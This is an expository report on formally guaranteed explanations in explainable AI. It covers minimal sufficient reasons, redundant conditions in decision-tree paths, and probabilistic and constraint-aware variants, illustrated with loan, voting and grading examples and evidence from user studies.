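# Completeness and brevity in AI explanations: do formally guaranteed explanations spare users redundant information?

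## Soundness, completeness and redundancy in an explanation

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why it produced a particular output, or of how it works in general. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to produce such accounts because many of the best-performing models, including large neural networks, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspection. The people who receive these explanations, such as borrowers, patients and job applicants, are mostly lay users with no training in AI or logic. How much to tell them is an old problem, since too much detail can overwhelm them and too little can leave out what they need. One branch of the field uses logical proof to compute short explanations, guaranteeing that the listed facts determine the output and that none of them is superfluous. Whether such explanations spare lay users confusing detail depends partly on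 the mathematics and partly on how people read them.

### One loan refusal, three explanations

Suppose a lender's model adds up points from seven features, which are inputs such as income. The lender approves any application that reaches 60 points, and one applicant gets 20.

| Feature | Applicant | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past year | two | 0 | 30 |
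| Debt | high | 0 | 25 |
| Income | middling | 10 | 15 |
| Savings | low | 2 | 10 |
| Time in current job | three years | 6 | 10 |
| Size of loan | large | 2 | 5 |
| Housing | rents | 0 | 5 |

The lender could send the applicant this whole score sheet, with the scoring rules and the pass mark. It could give only the main reason, "You missed payments." Or it could write, "You missed two payments and your debt is high, and we refuse every application with those two features."

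The last of these is easy to check, because full marks on the other five features would still give the applicant a total of only 45. Neither condition is enough alone. With full marks on everything else, someone with two missed payments would score 70 and someone with high debt would score 75. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a sufficient reason as a set of features that, once fixed at their actual values, determines the model's output whatever values the other features take. A condition is redundant if the remaining conditions guarantee the same output without it. A sufficient reason with no redundant conditions is called a minimal sufficient reason, an abductive explanation (AXp) or a prime implicant explanation.

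The score sheet also lists a sufficient reason, but only trivially. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) points out that the complete input is always a sufficient reason for its own output, which is why the size of a sufficient reason matters so much. Five of the seven entries on the sheet are redundant.

A minimal explanation is not necessarily the shortest one. Two missed payments, low savings and a middling income also guarantee refusal, because together they deduct 43 points and leave at most 57. Removing any one of the three makes approval possible again, so this set is also minimal, although it is longer than the pair. Bassan and colleagues distinguish "subset-minimal" (nothing can be removed without losing the guarantee) from "cardinally minimal" (no smaller set gives the guarantee). Without a qualifier, "minimal" means subset-minimal.

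The vocabulary for judging these letters comes largely from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013). Soundness is the extent to which everything in the explanation is true of the system, "nothing but the truth". Completeness is the extent to which the explanation describes all of the system, "the whole truth". Both terms come from formal logic, where a deductive system is sound if it generates only true statements and complete if it can generate every true one. Explaining a complicated model with a simpler one lowers soundness, while describing only part of the real model lowers completeness. The paper later varies these two properties separately in a music recommender. The third property, parsimony, means giving no more than the reader needs, and is usually measured by counting conditions, terms or steps.

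The score sheet is sound and complete, but not at all parsimonious. The headline reason is as parsimonious as an explanation can be, but its soundness depends on how the applicant interprets it. It is true if it means that missed payments lowered the score, but false if it means that they were enough for a refusal. The two-condition letter is sound and has no redundancy, but it covers only two of the seven features and omits the points and the pass mark. A formal method can therefore produce an explanation that is both sound and short, but the explanation is incomplete.

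Whether a condition is redundant also depends on what the explanation is for. Renting lowered this applicant's score by five points. That condition is redundant for proving that the refusal was certain, but it still affects the model's score, and an applicant who wants a better score next year might well want to know about it. Soundness concerns only whether the explanation matches the model, so a sound explanation can still describe a foolish lending policy or rest on a mistaken credit record.

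### Other meanings of "completeness"

The literature uses this word for several different things, and the two-condition letter passes some of the tests and fails others.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines completeness for feature attributions, which are explanations that score each feature's contribution to the output. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output for some baseline input. If the baseline is a perfect application, a list of the points our applicant lost is complete, because the losses add up to 80, the difference between the perfect score of 100 and the applicant's 20. But the list could omit the pass mark, and then it wouldn't explain why the applicant was refused.

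Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, instead call an explanation complete if it generalises well beyond the case that prompted it. One way to measure this is the share of all cases to which the explanation applies. If one applicant in twenty has both high debt and two missed payments, the letter scores 5%. Yet *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) ties completeness to having enough information to compute the output for a given input, and by that standard the letter is complete for this applicant.

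*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a large review, distinguishes two kinds of completeness. "Reasoning-completeness" is how much of the model's internal workings the explanation describes, and "output-completeness" is how well the explanation agrees with the model's outputs. Kulesza's sense of "completeness" is close to reasoning-completeness, and this report uses Kulesza's sense from here on.

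### Formal and heuristic explanations

A formal explanation comes from logical reasoning over the model and carries a proved guarantee. A researcher translates the model into logical or arithmetical constraints, then uses an automated reasoner to check whether any input with the same values for a chosen set of features yields a different output. If the reasoner proves that there is none, those values are a sufficient reason. For the lender's model, a few sums were enough. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, dates this work to 2018 and 2019 and describes the reasoning programs behind it and its main weakness, which is difficulty handling medium-sized and large neural networks.

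Heuristic explanations are estimated from samples or approximations and have no such guarantee. LIME, one of the best-known methods, makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that these two and 24 other methods all simulate the removal of features, for instance by substituting neutral values or averaging over many possible ones, and summarise how the model's behaviour changes.

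Sampling can make explanations unstable. *TRACE* (2026), a framework for auditing explanations, cites work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in which LIME gave qualitatively different explanations of the same prediction from one run to the next. But more careful computation would not turn a score into a guarantee, as a small example in Marques-Silva shows. In a decision tree with three features, the value of feature 1 alone fixes the output at ½ for the input being explained. Yet the exact SHAP score of feature 1 is zero, while features 2 and 3, which cannot change the output as long as feature 1 keeps its value, score −0.0625 and −0.25. Feature 1 scores zero because SHAP averages over the orders in which one might learn the features. Learning feature 1 first lowers the expected output, learning it last raises it, and here the effects cancel exactly. A defender of SHAP could fairly reply that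 it measures a feature's average contribution, not whether the feature was enough to fix the output, but a lay user who reads zero as "did not matter" will still be wrong.

Formal guarantees also differ in what they cover, so the description "formally guaranteed" is incomplete without saying what is guaranteed. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) identify the pixels of a stop sign most likely to tip a classifier towards "60 kph", and prove that changing those pixels by up to a set amount cannot cause that confusion. This guarantees resilience to limited changes but does not provide a sufficient reason.

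### The case for brevity and the case for fullness

People can hold only a few items in mind at once, and every extra condition in an explanation adds to cognitive load, the mental effort of reading and using it. The review of evaluation methods gives this as the reason explanations should be ["sparse, short and not redundant"]. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a similar rule for conversation, the maxim of quantity, under which cooperative speakers are as informative as the exchange requires and no more. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event; they select one or two causes and treat those as the explanation.

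In one experiment covered by that survey, Tetlock and Boettger told participants how many hours a week a student called David spent studying and had them predict his grades. The predictions became less extreme when the description also contained irrelevant facts about David. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared once participants learned that the facts had been drawn at random. Readers apparently assume that each fact was included for a reason. If so, a superfluous condition in an explanation wastes their time and may also lead them to give the relevant conditions less weight. The parallel with formal redundancy is loose, though, because a redundant condition such as renting may really have affected the model's output.

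A preference for simple explanations is not a reliable guide to true ones. Lombrozo described a patient with several symptoms to people and asked them to choose between one disease and a combination of diseases. They tended to choose the single disease even when the figures they were given made the combination more likely, although the figures weakened the preference. Researchers in formal explanation have mostly assumed that smaller explanations are better. Bassan and colleagues call this a "well-established principle" in one place and "a common assumption" in another. They also cite studies in which explanations in the form of conditions helped people predict a model's output better than additive scores did, but that comparison of formats does not show whether fewer conditions are better than more.

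The case for fuller explanations starts from the fact that readers can fill gaps with wrong guesses. Suppose the applicant gets the two-condition letter, pays off the debt and applies again. The new score is at most 45, and the lender refuses again. The letter was accurate, but the applicant had assumed that fixing one of the two conditions would be enough to get the loan. Paying off the debt removed that particular guarantee of refusal, but the other minimal reason (missed payments, low savings and middling income) still applied, and the letter had not mentioned it.

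Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, attribute such guesses to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe that they understand a system in more detail than they do. An explanation that is easy to read can make this worse by leading readers to generalise. They argue that listing everything the explanation leaves out would not help, because the list would be enormous and would overwhelm people. They propose pairing an explanation with a second one chosen to prevent the most likely misreading. For example, a patient who sees that cholesterol contributed most to a predicted heart attack risk may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. The second explanation would show a combination of changes that alters the prediction. The paper leaves testing this proposal with users to future work.

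### How researchers measure understanding

In forward simulation, people predict the system's output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) had participants predict once without explanations and again after seeing them, and measured the explanations' effect as the change in accuracy. The inputs must be new because an explanation can give the answer away, a problem that *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) discusses. The choice of new inputs matters just as much. Readers of the two-condition letter should get ten out of ten if all ten test applicants have high debt and two missed payments, but the letter gives them almost no help with applicants who lack that combination. Some researchers now replace the human participants with language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these can predict the output without using the explanation.

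Questions about how the system works test a person's mental model, which is their own picture of the system. Kulesza and colleagues, for example, counted the correct statements their participants made about the recommender and subtracted the incorrect ones. Such tests can identify a person who predicts well from a rule of thumb but misunderstands the mechanism. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) found few studies that examined mental models directly, and some of those relied on self-reports. Time taken is easier to record but harder to interpret, since a fast reader may have found the explanation clear or may have skimmed it, so researchers need an accuracy score as well. Researchers often measure cognitive load with a questionnaire on mental effort.

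Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Participants mark their agreement with a sentence such as "I understand this decision algorithm", but their answers reflect how well they feel they understand. In the experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 59% of participants said they understood how the AI worked when its explanations were fully correct, compared with 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct. Five different self-ratings correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83) but hardly at all with forward simulation (.24 at most). Asking people to explain a mechanism in detail can reduce false confidence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts the classic study by Rozenblit and Keil, whose participants were confident that they knew how zippers and bicycles work until they had to explain them.

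People can rate an explanation highly even when it has no connection to the system's reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an explanation had helped them see how an AI reached its answer. They rated explanations generated separately, after the AI had answered, highest and the AI's own reasoning traces lowest. Participants noticed wrong answers less often when the explanations were more convincing.

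## Decision trees: removing conditions that a prediction does not need

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests. Each test concerns one feature, each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, and the leaf gives the prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use a small textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read a post in a discussion forum. It has four paths from the first test to a leaf:

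| Length | Thread | Author | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | not tested | not tested | skips |
| short | new | not tested | reads |
| short | follow-up | unknown | skips |
| short | follow-up | known | reads |

The usual explanation of a prediction is the path that led to it. A short follow-up post by a known author takes the last path, so the explanation is "The post is short, it continues a thread and the author is known." This is a sufficient reason because every post with those three values ends at the same leaf. Paths tend to be much shorter than the full list of features, which is a major reason people consider trees easy to interpret. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman as saying that "trees rate an A+" on interpretability.

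But the thread condition in this explanation is redundant, because the tree predicts "reads" for any short post by a known author. If the post had started a new thread, the tree would have made that prediction one test earlier.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Write f for the model, v for the input to be explained and S for a set of features. S is a sufficient reason if

*for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i in S, then f(x) = f(v).*

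It is minimal if no smaller set contained in S has the same property. Nobody has to check all those smaller sets. Adding a feature to a sufficient reason never breaks the guarantee, so if S could lose several features at once, it could also lose just one of them. It is therefore enough to try removing features singly, which gives a simple procedure:

1. Fix the features on the path at the values the path requires, and leave all other features free.
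2. Free one of the fixed features. Search the tree from the top, following every branch at a test of a free feature and only the matching branch at a test of a fixed one.
3. If the search reaches a leaf with a different prediction, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
4. Do the same for each remaining feature on the path. The features that are still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient reason.

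For the short follow-up post by a known author, freeing the length opens the branch for long posts, which leads to "skips", so the length is fixed again. Freeing the thread opens the branch for new threads, which leads to "reads". The follow-up branch also leads to "reads" because the author is still fixed as known, so the thread stays free. Freeing the author as well allows a follow-up by an unknown author, which leads to "skips", so the author is fixed again. The result is "short, known author".

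One pass through the features is enough, because freeing more features can only make more branches reachable. A feature that had to be put back at one step therefore could not be removed later. The running time grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree times the number of features.

The procedure removes whole features but does not loosen the conditions that remain. In a tree for predicting reoffending that Izza and colleagues examine, one path requires two or three prior offences, an age of 25 or under and no juvenile crimes. The procedure removes the condition on juvenile crimes. The remaining explanation still specifies "two or three" prior offences, although people with four or more get the same prediction. A reader could easily conclude that a fourth offence would have changed the prediction. Later research has also tackled this problem. *Trustable Explainable AI*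 (Marques-Silva, 2026) mentions methods for computing the most general version of an explanation.

### Ten conditions where one would do

Redundancy can be far worse than one condition in three. Suppose a function has ten yes/no inputs and outputs "true" if any of them is "yes". A tree for this function tests the inputs one after another and predicts "true" at the first "yes". If only the last input is "yes", the path lists ten conditions, nine "no" and one "yes". The last condition alone guarantees the prediction. The deletion procedure removes the other nine one by one, because a "yes" on any of them would lead to the same prediction.

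With a hundred inputs, 99 of the hundred conditions would be redundant, so the number of redundant conditions has no upper limit. A better learning program could not avoid this, because every accurate tree for this function has such a path. Izza and colleagues prove this by imagining an adversary who chooses the order of the tests. Whichever input comes first, a "no" leaves the same problem with one fewer input.

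The practical effect depends on how many cases go that far down the tree. If each input is a fair coin toss, half of all cases stop at the first test, and the average path has about two conditions. But if the inputs are ten fault sensors that rarely go off, any of them is about equally likely to have triggered a given alarm, and the path for an alarm lists five or six conditions on average, even though one is enough.

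### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. One was Interpretable AI, a product designed to learn readable trees, which they limited to six tests per path. The other was ITI, an older program that tends to grow deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's contained at least one redundant feature. The averages conceal large differences between datasets, as these results for Interpretable AI show:

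| Dataset | Paths with redundancy | Average share of features redundant on those paths | Largest share on any path |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 86% | 45% | 80% |
| mushroom | 80% | 24% | 33% |
| lending | 73% | 25% | 50% |
| adult | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| bank | 5% | 18% | 20% |
| pendigits | 0% | none | none |

The redundancy looks worse in the second column than in the third. These paths test at most six features, so a quarter of a path's conditions is one or two. The saving for a borrower is real but modest. An explanation from the lending tree would typically have had five or six conditions to read and would now have four or five.

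Explanations from deep trees can shrink much more. In an ITI tree for the "fars" dataset, one path of 48 tests shrank to nine features, and in a thyroid tree a path of 40 tests shrank to five or six. Some of this reduction probably comes from merging tests, since ITI often tests the same feature several times along a path. Even so, it makes explanations that hardly anyone would read short enough that people might read them.

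Redundant paths covered an average of 20.1% of all possible inputs in Interpretable AI's trees and 37.7% in ITI's. These percentages weight every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that no real case has, so they do not measure the share of actual people who would receive a redundant explanation.

Carefully built trees can also have redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues list 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and every one has a redundant path. They include the opening example of the 1984 book on trees that Breiman co-wrote, where two of the four paths are redundant. The list is not a random sample, but it suggests that experts overlook such conditions or do not mind them. In four trees from two programs that search for the best small tree, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. One path in a tic-tac-toe tree gives the contents of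 five squares when two would be enough to determine the prediction.

Removing the redundancy takes very little time. For Interpretable AI's trees it took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, compared with 70 seconds for training. For ITI's trees it took 0.29 seconds, which is longer than training took.

### Must interpretable models be explained?

Some researchers recommend decision trees and related models for high-stakes decisions because people can read them. *No silver bullet* (2023) extends the criticism of trees to two of these related models, decision lists and decision sets. A decision list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. A decision set is an unordered collection of such rules.

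With a decision list, the obvious explanation (the conditions of the rule that applies) can be false as well as too long. In one example, that rule has three conditions, but they do not guarantee the prediction because changing two other features would make an earlier rule apply first. The minimal sufficient reason, which few people would find by reading the list, keeps two of the three conditions and adds one that stops the earlier rule from applying.

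To be safe, a reader could explain a decision list's prediction by giving the conditions of the rule that applied and, for each earlier rule with a different prediction, the first condition that failed. *No silver bullet* measures how redundant such explanations are in lists learned by a program called CN2, and how redundant paths are in decision trees. The highest dataset averages were about 50% of conditions for the lists and 60% for Interpretable AI's trees, but on many datasets at least some cases had no redundancy. For decision sets the paper offers only arguments, mainly that two rules with different predictions may apply to the same input, or no rule may apply, which leaves it unclear what an explanation should guarantee.

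The paper concludes that even interpretable models must be explained, meaning that a program should compute their explanations. It calls a model comprehensible only if a person can inspect it by hand and find a set of features that is both sufficient and irreducible. Trees and lists often fail this test. Marques-Silva goes further, describing proposals to replace complex models with interpretable ones as "largely discredited".

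That seems too strong, because it depends on the word "irreducible". Someone might prefer a tree because its explanations come from the model itself, whereas LIME and similar methods only approximate a model's behaviour. Redundant paths don't undermine that preference, since a path with an unnecessary condition is still true and still guarantees the prediction. Izza and colleagues are more careful, and limit their criticism to interpretability in the sense of having succinct explanations. They still see an advantage in trees, because a computer can find a minimal sufficient reason for any prediction almost instantly. On that view, the results support using trees with a small program that trims their explanations.

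### Are the shorter explanations easier to understand?

None of this work tests readers. *No silver bullet* discusses a published tree for diagnosing heart disease in which at least ten of the 19 conditions on one path are redundant. It calls the shorter version "far easier to understand" but offers no measurement. To support the general claim that people need succinct explanations, both papers rely on psychologist George Miller's 1956 article "The magical number seven, plus or minus two", about the limits on how much information people can process at once.

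Miller's limit only partly supports deleting conditions. If people can handle about seven items, then every path in the trees with at most six tests was already short enough, and cutting six conditions to five does not cross any threshold that the article describes. The limit gives better support for deletion in the heart disease tree and the paths of 40 or 48 tests, where it brings an unmanageable list down to roughly the right size. Even there, a limit on what people can hold in mind may not apply directly to a written explanation, which they can reread.

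Izza and colleagues give another reason, which does not depend on memory. An unnecessary condition in a medical explanation could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that irrelevant facts about a student made people's predictions of his grades less extreme. The concern would apply to short paths as well as long ones. But an unnecessary condition might also help, for example by showing where a case sits in the tree, and only experiments with readers can show which effect is larger.

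### What the tree did and what would have been enough

A path and a minimal sufficient reason are both sound explanations, but the path is more complete because it records how the tree reached its answer. The tree tested the author of our post only because the post was a follow-up. Someone who is told "short, known author" learns what was enough for the prediction, but may never discover that the tree also checks whether a post is a follow-up.

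Suppose a lender's tree tests an applicant's sex on the way to a refusal, although the applicant's other details guarantee refusal for either sex. The deletion procedure can remove sex from the explanation. That is correct for this refusal, but an auditor who saw only minimal reasons might not find out that the lender's model uses sex.

One argument for minimal reasons is that the order of tests in a tree is often an accident of how the program built it. If we rebuild the post-reading tree to test the author before the thread, it still makes the same prediction for every possible post, but the path for our post becomes "short, known author", with no thread condition to remove. A short post by an unknown author that starts a new thread now has a redundant author condition in its path. The minimal reason for our post is the same in both trees because it depends on which posts get which predictions,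 which is probably what most people want to know when they ask why they got a particular result.

This defence does not help the auditor, who wants to know how the model works. But a single path would not help much either. The auditor needs the whole tree, because the test in question might be on another branch.

Izza and colleagues draw their explanations only from features on the path, so they still take into account what the tree did. For example, given a long follow-up post by an unknown author, the tree tests only the length and predicts "skips", so "long" is a sufficient reason. "Follow-up, unknown author" is also sufficient, since the tree predicts "skips" for such a post whatever its length, but the tree tested neither feature here. Izza and colleagues accept that someone could understand this second reason, but still treat the length as the only explanation of interest.

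### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

As with the loan refusal, the minimal reasons here differ in length, because "long" has one condition and "follow-up, unknown author" has two. The deletion procedure can find either one, depending on where it starts and the order in which it frees features. If it starts with all three features fixed and frees the length first, the prediction stays the same, but it must then keep both the thread and the author. If it frees the thread and the author first, only the length remains. Starting from the path rules out the longer reason here, but one path can still contain minimal reasons of different sizes. A path of 42 tests in the "fars" tree contained nine minimal reasons, each with 10 to 14 features.

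Finding the smallest one is a different kind of problem, and contrastive explanations help to show why. A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why not some other prediction?" Formally, it is a set of features C for which

*there is an input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i outside C, and f(x) ≠ f(v),*

and from which nothing can be removed without losing that property. In other words, changing the features in C can change the prediction while everything else stays as it is. For the long follow-up by an unknown author there are two. One is length and thread, because a short post that starts a new thread gets "reads". The other is length and author, because a short follow-up by a known author does too.

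A sufficient reason has to block every such change, so it must contain at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. Length is in both, so it is enough on its own. Without length, the reason needs both the thread and the author, because each blocks only one of the changes. In general, the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal sufficient reason.

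The smallest sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set of features that blocks every change. Picking features one at a time may not find it, because a feature that looks good at first can force several extra choices later. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision tree's prediction has a sufficient reason with at most a given number of features. No known algorithm solves problems of this kind quickly in every case. The proof shows that a fast method would also solve a well-known hard problem about networks, deciding whether a given number of points can link directly to all the others. By contrast, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that a simple and fast algorithm finds a *minimal* sufficient reason.

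The shortest explanation is harder to find for a tree than for a model that adds up points. With a points model, such as the lender's score sheet, one can rank the features by how much they contributed to the result and take them from the top until the result is certain. For the refusal, this method gives missed payments and high debt as the shortest explanation. In a tree, the importance of one feature depends on the values of others, so no single ranking works.

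The problem remains hard even with a looser guarantee. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, considers reasons that fix the output for most but not all inputs. Kozachinskiy proves that no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish trees where a handful of features is enough for a guarantee that almost always holds from trees where even a guarantee that rarely holds requires nearly every feature. The proof assumes that SAT, the standard hard problem of logic, has no algorithm that runs in only slightly more than polynomial time.

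These results concern the worst case. A path with six features has only 64 subsets, so a computer can quickly check them all and pick the smallest that works. For larger problems, Izza and colleagues show how to encode the search for existing optimisation programs. The hardness matters mainly for deep trees and for explanations that may use any feature, not just those on the path.

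## When minimal explanations are still too many or too long

The deletion procedure stops when it can't remove any more conditions. The result may still be one of thousands of equally good explanations, or it may be too long to use.

Suppose five committee members vote on a proposal, a simple majority decides, and all five vote yes. Three yes votes are enough to guarantee that the proposal passes, but two are not, so each of the ten possible groups of three is a minimal sufficient reason. For a unanimous committee of 21, there are 352,716 minimal sufficient reasons, each a group of 11 votes.

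A program usually reports just one of them. "Anna, Ben and Carla voted yes" is sound and has no redundant condition, but it wrongly suggests that those three votes mattered more than the other two. Listing all ten groups would correct that impression but would be very repetitive. "At least three of the five voted yes" would be better than either, but the deletion procedure cannot produce it because a sufficient reason has to be a set of feature values.

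### Features that depend on each other

By the standard definition, a sufficient reason must hold even for combinations of values that never occur. Cooper and Amgoud, in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, study what goes wrong. In one of their examples, a model has two features, sex and pregnancy, and outputs "yes" for anyone who is female or pregnant. The example assumes that only women can be pregnant, which leaves three kinds of people:

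| Person | Output |
|---|---|
| man | no |
| woman, not pregnant | yes |
| woman, pregnant | yes |

Under the standard definition, the explanation for a man needs two conditions, "male and not pregnant", because the model would output "yes" for a pregnant man. The example assumes that men cannot be pregnant, so "male" is enough if the program checks only possible people.

Leaving out impossible cases can therefore shorten an explanation, but it can also create new ones. Suppose a different model approves a drug for anyone who is not pregnant, regardless of sex. If a man asks why it approved the drug for him, the natural answer is "not pregnant". But once pregnant men are excluded as impossible, "male" also guarantees approval, so it counts as a minimal sufficient reason even though the model doesn't use sex. Cooper and Amgoud call such reasons superfluous and show that there can be very many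 of them. For example, a model might have eleven yes/no features but use only the eleventh, which is "yes" exactly when at least five of the other ten are. If all eleven are "yes", the eleventh is a sufficient reason by itself, and so is each of the 252 sets of five other features.

Their repair uses coverage, the set of possible cases to which an explanation applies:

*cov(E) = all possible cases x that satisfy every condition in E.*

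The method keeps a sufficient reason only if no other sufficient reason for the same case covers everything it covers and more. "Not pregnant" covers all men and some women, while "male" covers only the men, so the method drops "male". For a pregnant woman in the earlier example, it likewise replaces "pregnant" with "female". It also drops all 252 extra reasons in the eleven-feature example, because any five "yes" values imply that the eleventh is also "yes". If two explanations cover the same cases, such as a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit, the strictest version of the method keeps only one.

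This reduces the number of explanations, but the ones kept can be longer than the ones removed. Suppose a model flags women aged 15 to 50, and every pregnant patient belongs to that group. "Pregnant" would be a reason with one condition. "Female, aged 15 to 50" has two, but it covers more people, so the coverage rule selects it. That is probably the better explanation, since it names what the model uses. The rule doesn't help with the committee, though, because Cooper and Amgoud prove that when features are independent, their minimal coverage-based explanations are the same as the ordinary minimal reasons, so all ten groups remain.

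The method also takes more computation. Even checking whether a set of conditions is sufficient is hard in general, because a program may have to consider every input. To apply the coverage rule, the program must also rule out every explanation with wider coverage, and each one needs its own check over all possible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this moves the problem up one level in the standard hierarchy of hard problems, from co-NP-complete to Π₂ᵖ-complete.

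The paper also offers a faster version that checks only a sample of cases, but its guarantee holds only for that sample. For example, a program whose sample included no platypus might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds milk to its young, and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations apply to a platypus, so they conflict. Either version works only if somebody has listed the constraints or the sample reflects them. The paper leaves learning constraints from data to future work.

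### Ranges in place of exact values

A minimal reason can also be too narrow, like the "two or three" prior offences in the reoffending tree. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues deal with this in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* by widening each condition. An inflated explanation replaces each ordinary condition xᵢ = vᵢ with xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ, where Eᵢ is a set of values that contains vᵢ and cannot grow without breaking the guarantee.

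The main example is a student's grade. The final score is the higher of two marks: the mark for an optional project, or a weighted average of the other marks (30% quiz, 60% exam, 10% homework). A score of at least 7 earns a B, and at least 9 earns an A. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. One minimal reason is "quiz 5, project 8", because even full marks on the exam and homework would bring the average to only 8.5. The inflated version is "quiz between 0 and 6.6, project between 7 and 8.8". It uses the same two features but also shows the student roughly how much higher the quiz or project mark would have to be before an A became possible.

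To find the ranges, the program moves one limit at a time in small steps and checks the guarantee after each step, so the ranges can end up slightly narrower than necessary. Any project mark below 9 would preserve the B, but the program moved in steps of 0.2 and stopped at 8.8. The order also matters, because widening one condition can limit how far another can be widened.

For categories, the program tries adding one value after another. In another example, a model rates a young driver with a red car as an accident risk. The ordinary reason is "young, red car", and the inflated one is "young or senior, and a red, blue, green or black car". The driver learns that repainting the car blue would change nothing, but has six values to read instead of two. Counting features misses that extra reading. (Here it would be shorter to list the exceptions: "not a middle-aged adult, and the car is neither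 silver nor white".)

Izza and colleagues tested the method on 35 random forests, models in which 100 decision trees vote on the output. Inflating an explanation took 7.7 seconds on average. The inflated explanations applied to about seven times as many possible inputs as the originals for a lending dataset, and about 200 times as many for a census dataset. By design, inflation doesn't change the number of features, so it can't shorten a long explanation. The lending explanations were already short, using 2.2 of nine features on average, but those for a German credit dataset used 12.3 of 21 and those for a set of sonar readings used 35.9 of 60, even though none contained a redundant condition.

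### Explanations that almost always hold

A long list may be the price of certainty. *Probabilistic* explanations accept a small chance of error in return for fewer conditions. The aim is to find the smallest set S for which the output stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random:

*Pr[f(z) = f(x), given that zᵢ = xᵢ for all features i in S] ≥ δ.*

Setting δ to 1 gives back the ordinary sufficient reason. For the unanimous committee, let a fair coin decide each vote that the explanation leaves out:

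| Yes votes listed | What the other members must do | Probability that the proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| three | nothing | 100% |
| two | at least one of three votes yes | 1 − 1/8 = 87.5% |
| one | at least two of four vote yes | 11/16 = 68.75% |

If δ is 85%, two names are enough, and if it is 65%, one is. The reduction can be much larger. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* describes a points model with a thousand yes/no features and a pass mark of 1,250. The first feature is worth 1,000 points and the others are worth one point each. If an input has all thousand features, a guaranteed explanation needs the first feature and 250 others. The first feature alone gives the same output with a probability above 99.9999%.

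The reader can no longer treat the listed conditions as enough to guarantee the outcome. With two yes votes listed, one in eight ways of filling in the other votes defeats the proposal. An explanation that names the two voters but omits the percentage is therefore unsound if read as a guarantee.

Accepting a high probability instead of a guarantee also makes the deletion procedure unreliable. The procedure assumes that adding a true condition never weakens an explanation, but an added condition can lower a probability. Suppose the fifth member, Emil, had voted no. "Anna and Ben voted yes" still gives 87.5%, but adding the fact that Emil voted no lowers the figure to 75%. A program that removes one condition at a time can therefore stop at a set that looks minimal, even though removing two conditions together would have worked. Bassan and colleagues, in their comparison of formal explanations,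 note that this makes it NP-hard to find even a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for a decision tree, whereas a guaranteed one is easy to find.

They show that this difficulty disappears for *global* explanations, which are sets of features that settle the output well on average over all cases. Revealing another feature never lowers that average, so deletion works again. But a global explanation only identifies the committee members whose votes are generally worth knowing, so someone asking about one particular result still needs a local explanation.

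### Where the percentages come from

The 87.5% depends on the assumption that votes are coin tosses. If Carla, David and Emil instead always vote together, and are as likely to vote yes as no, Anna's and Ben's yes votes give a probability of only 50%, while Carla's yes vote alone gives 100%. If every member independently votes yes 90% of the time, the proposal has a 99.1% probability of passing before any vote is known, so with δ at 95% the smallest explanation is empty. A lender that refuses nearly everyone could likewise give an empty explanation for each refusal.

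*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* gives the example of a bank customer, and interprets a 95% reason as meaning that 95% of applicants with the same profile would also be rejected. Its definition, however, gives equal weight to every combination of the unlisted features, so the 95% is the share of possible applications that the bank would reject. This equals the share of actual applicants only if every combination is equally common among them. A program could instead draw the unlisted features from past applications, which would preserve the links between income, savings and debt. But the figure would then depend on who had applied before, and a lay user couldn't check it.

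Relaxing the guarantee did not make the smallest explanation of a decision tree easier to find, and it does not help with other models either. The same paper summarises what researchers have proved:

| Model | Smallest reason that always holds | Smallest reason that holds with probability δ |
|---|---|---|
| points model | fast | no fast exact method |
| decision tree | NP-hard | NP-hard |
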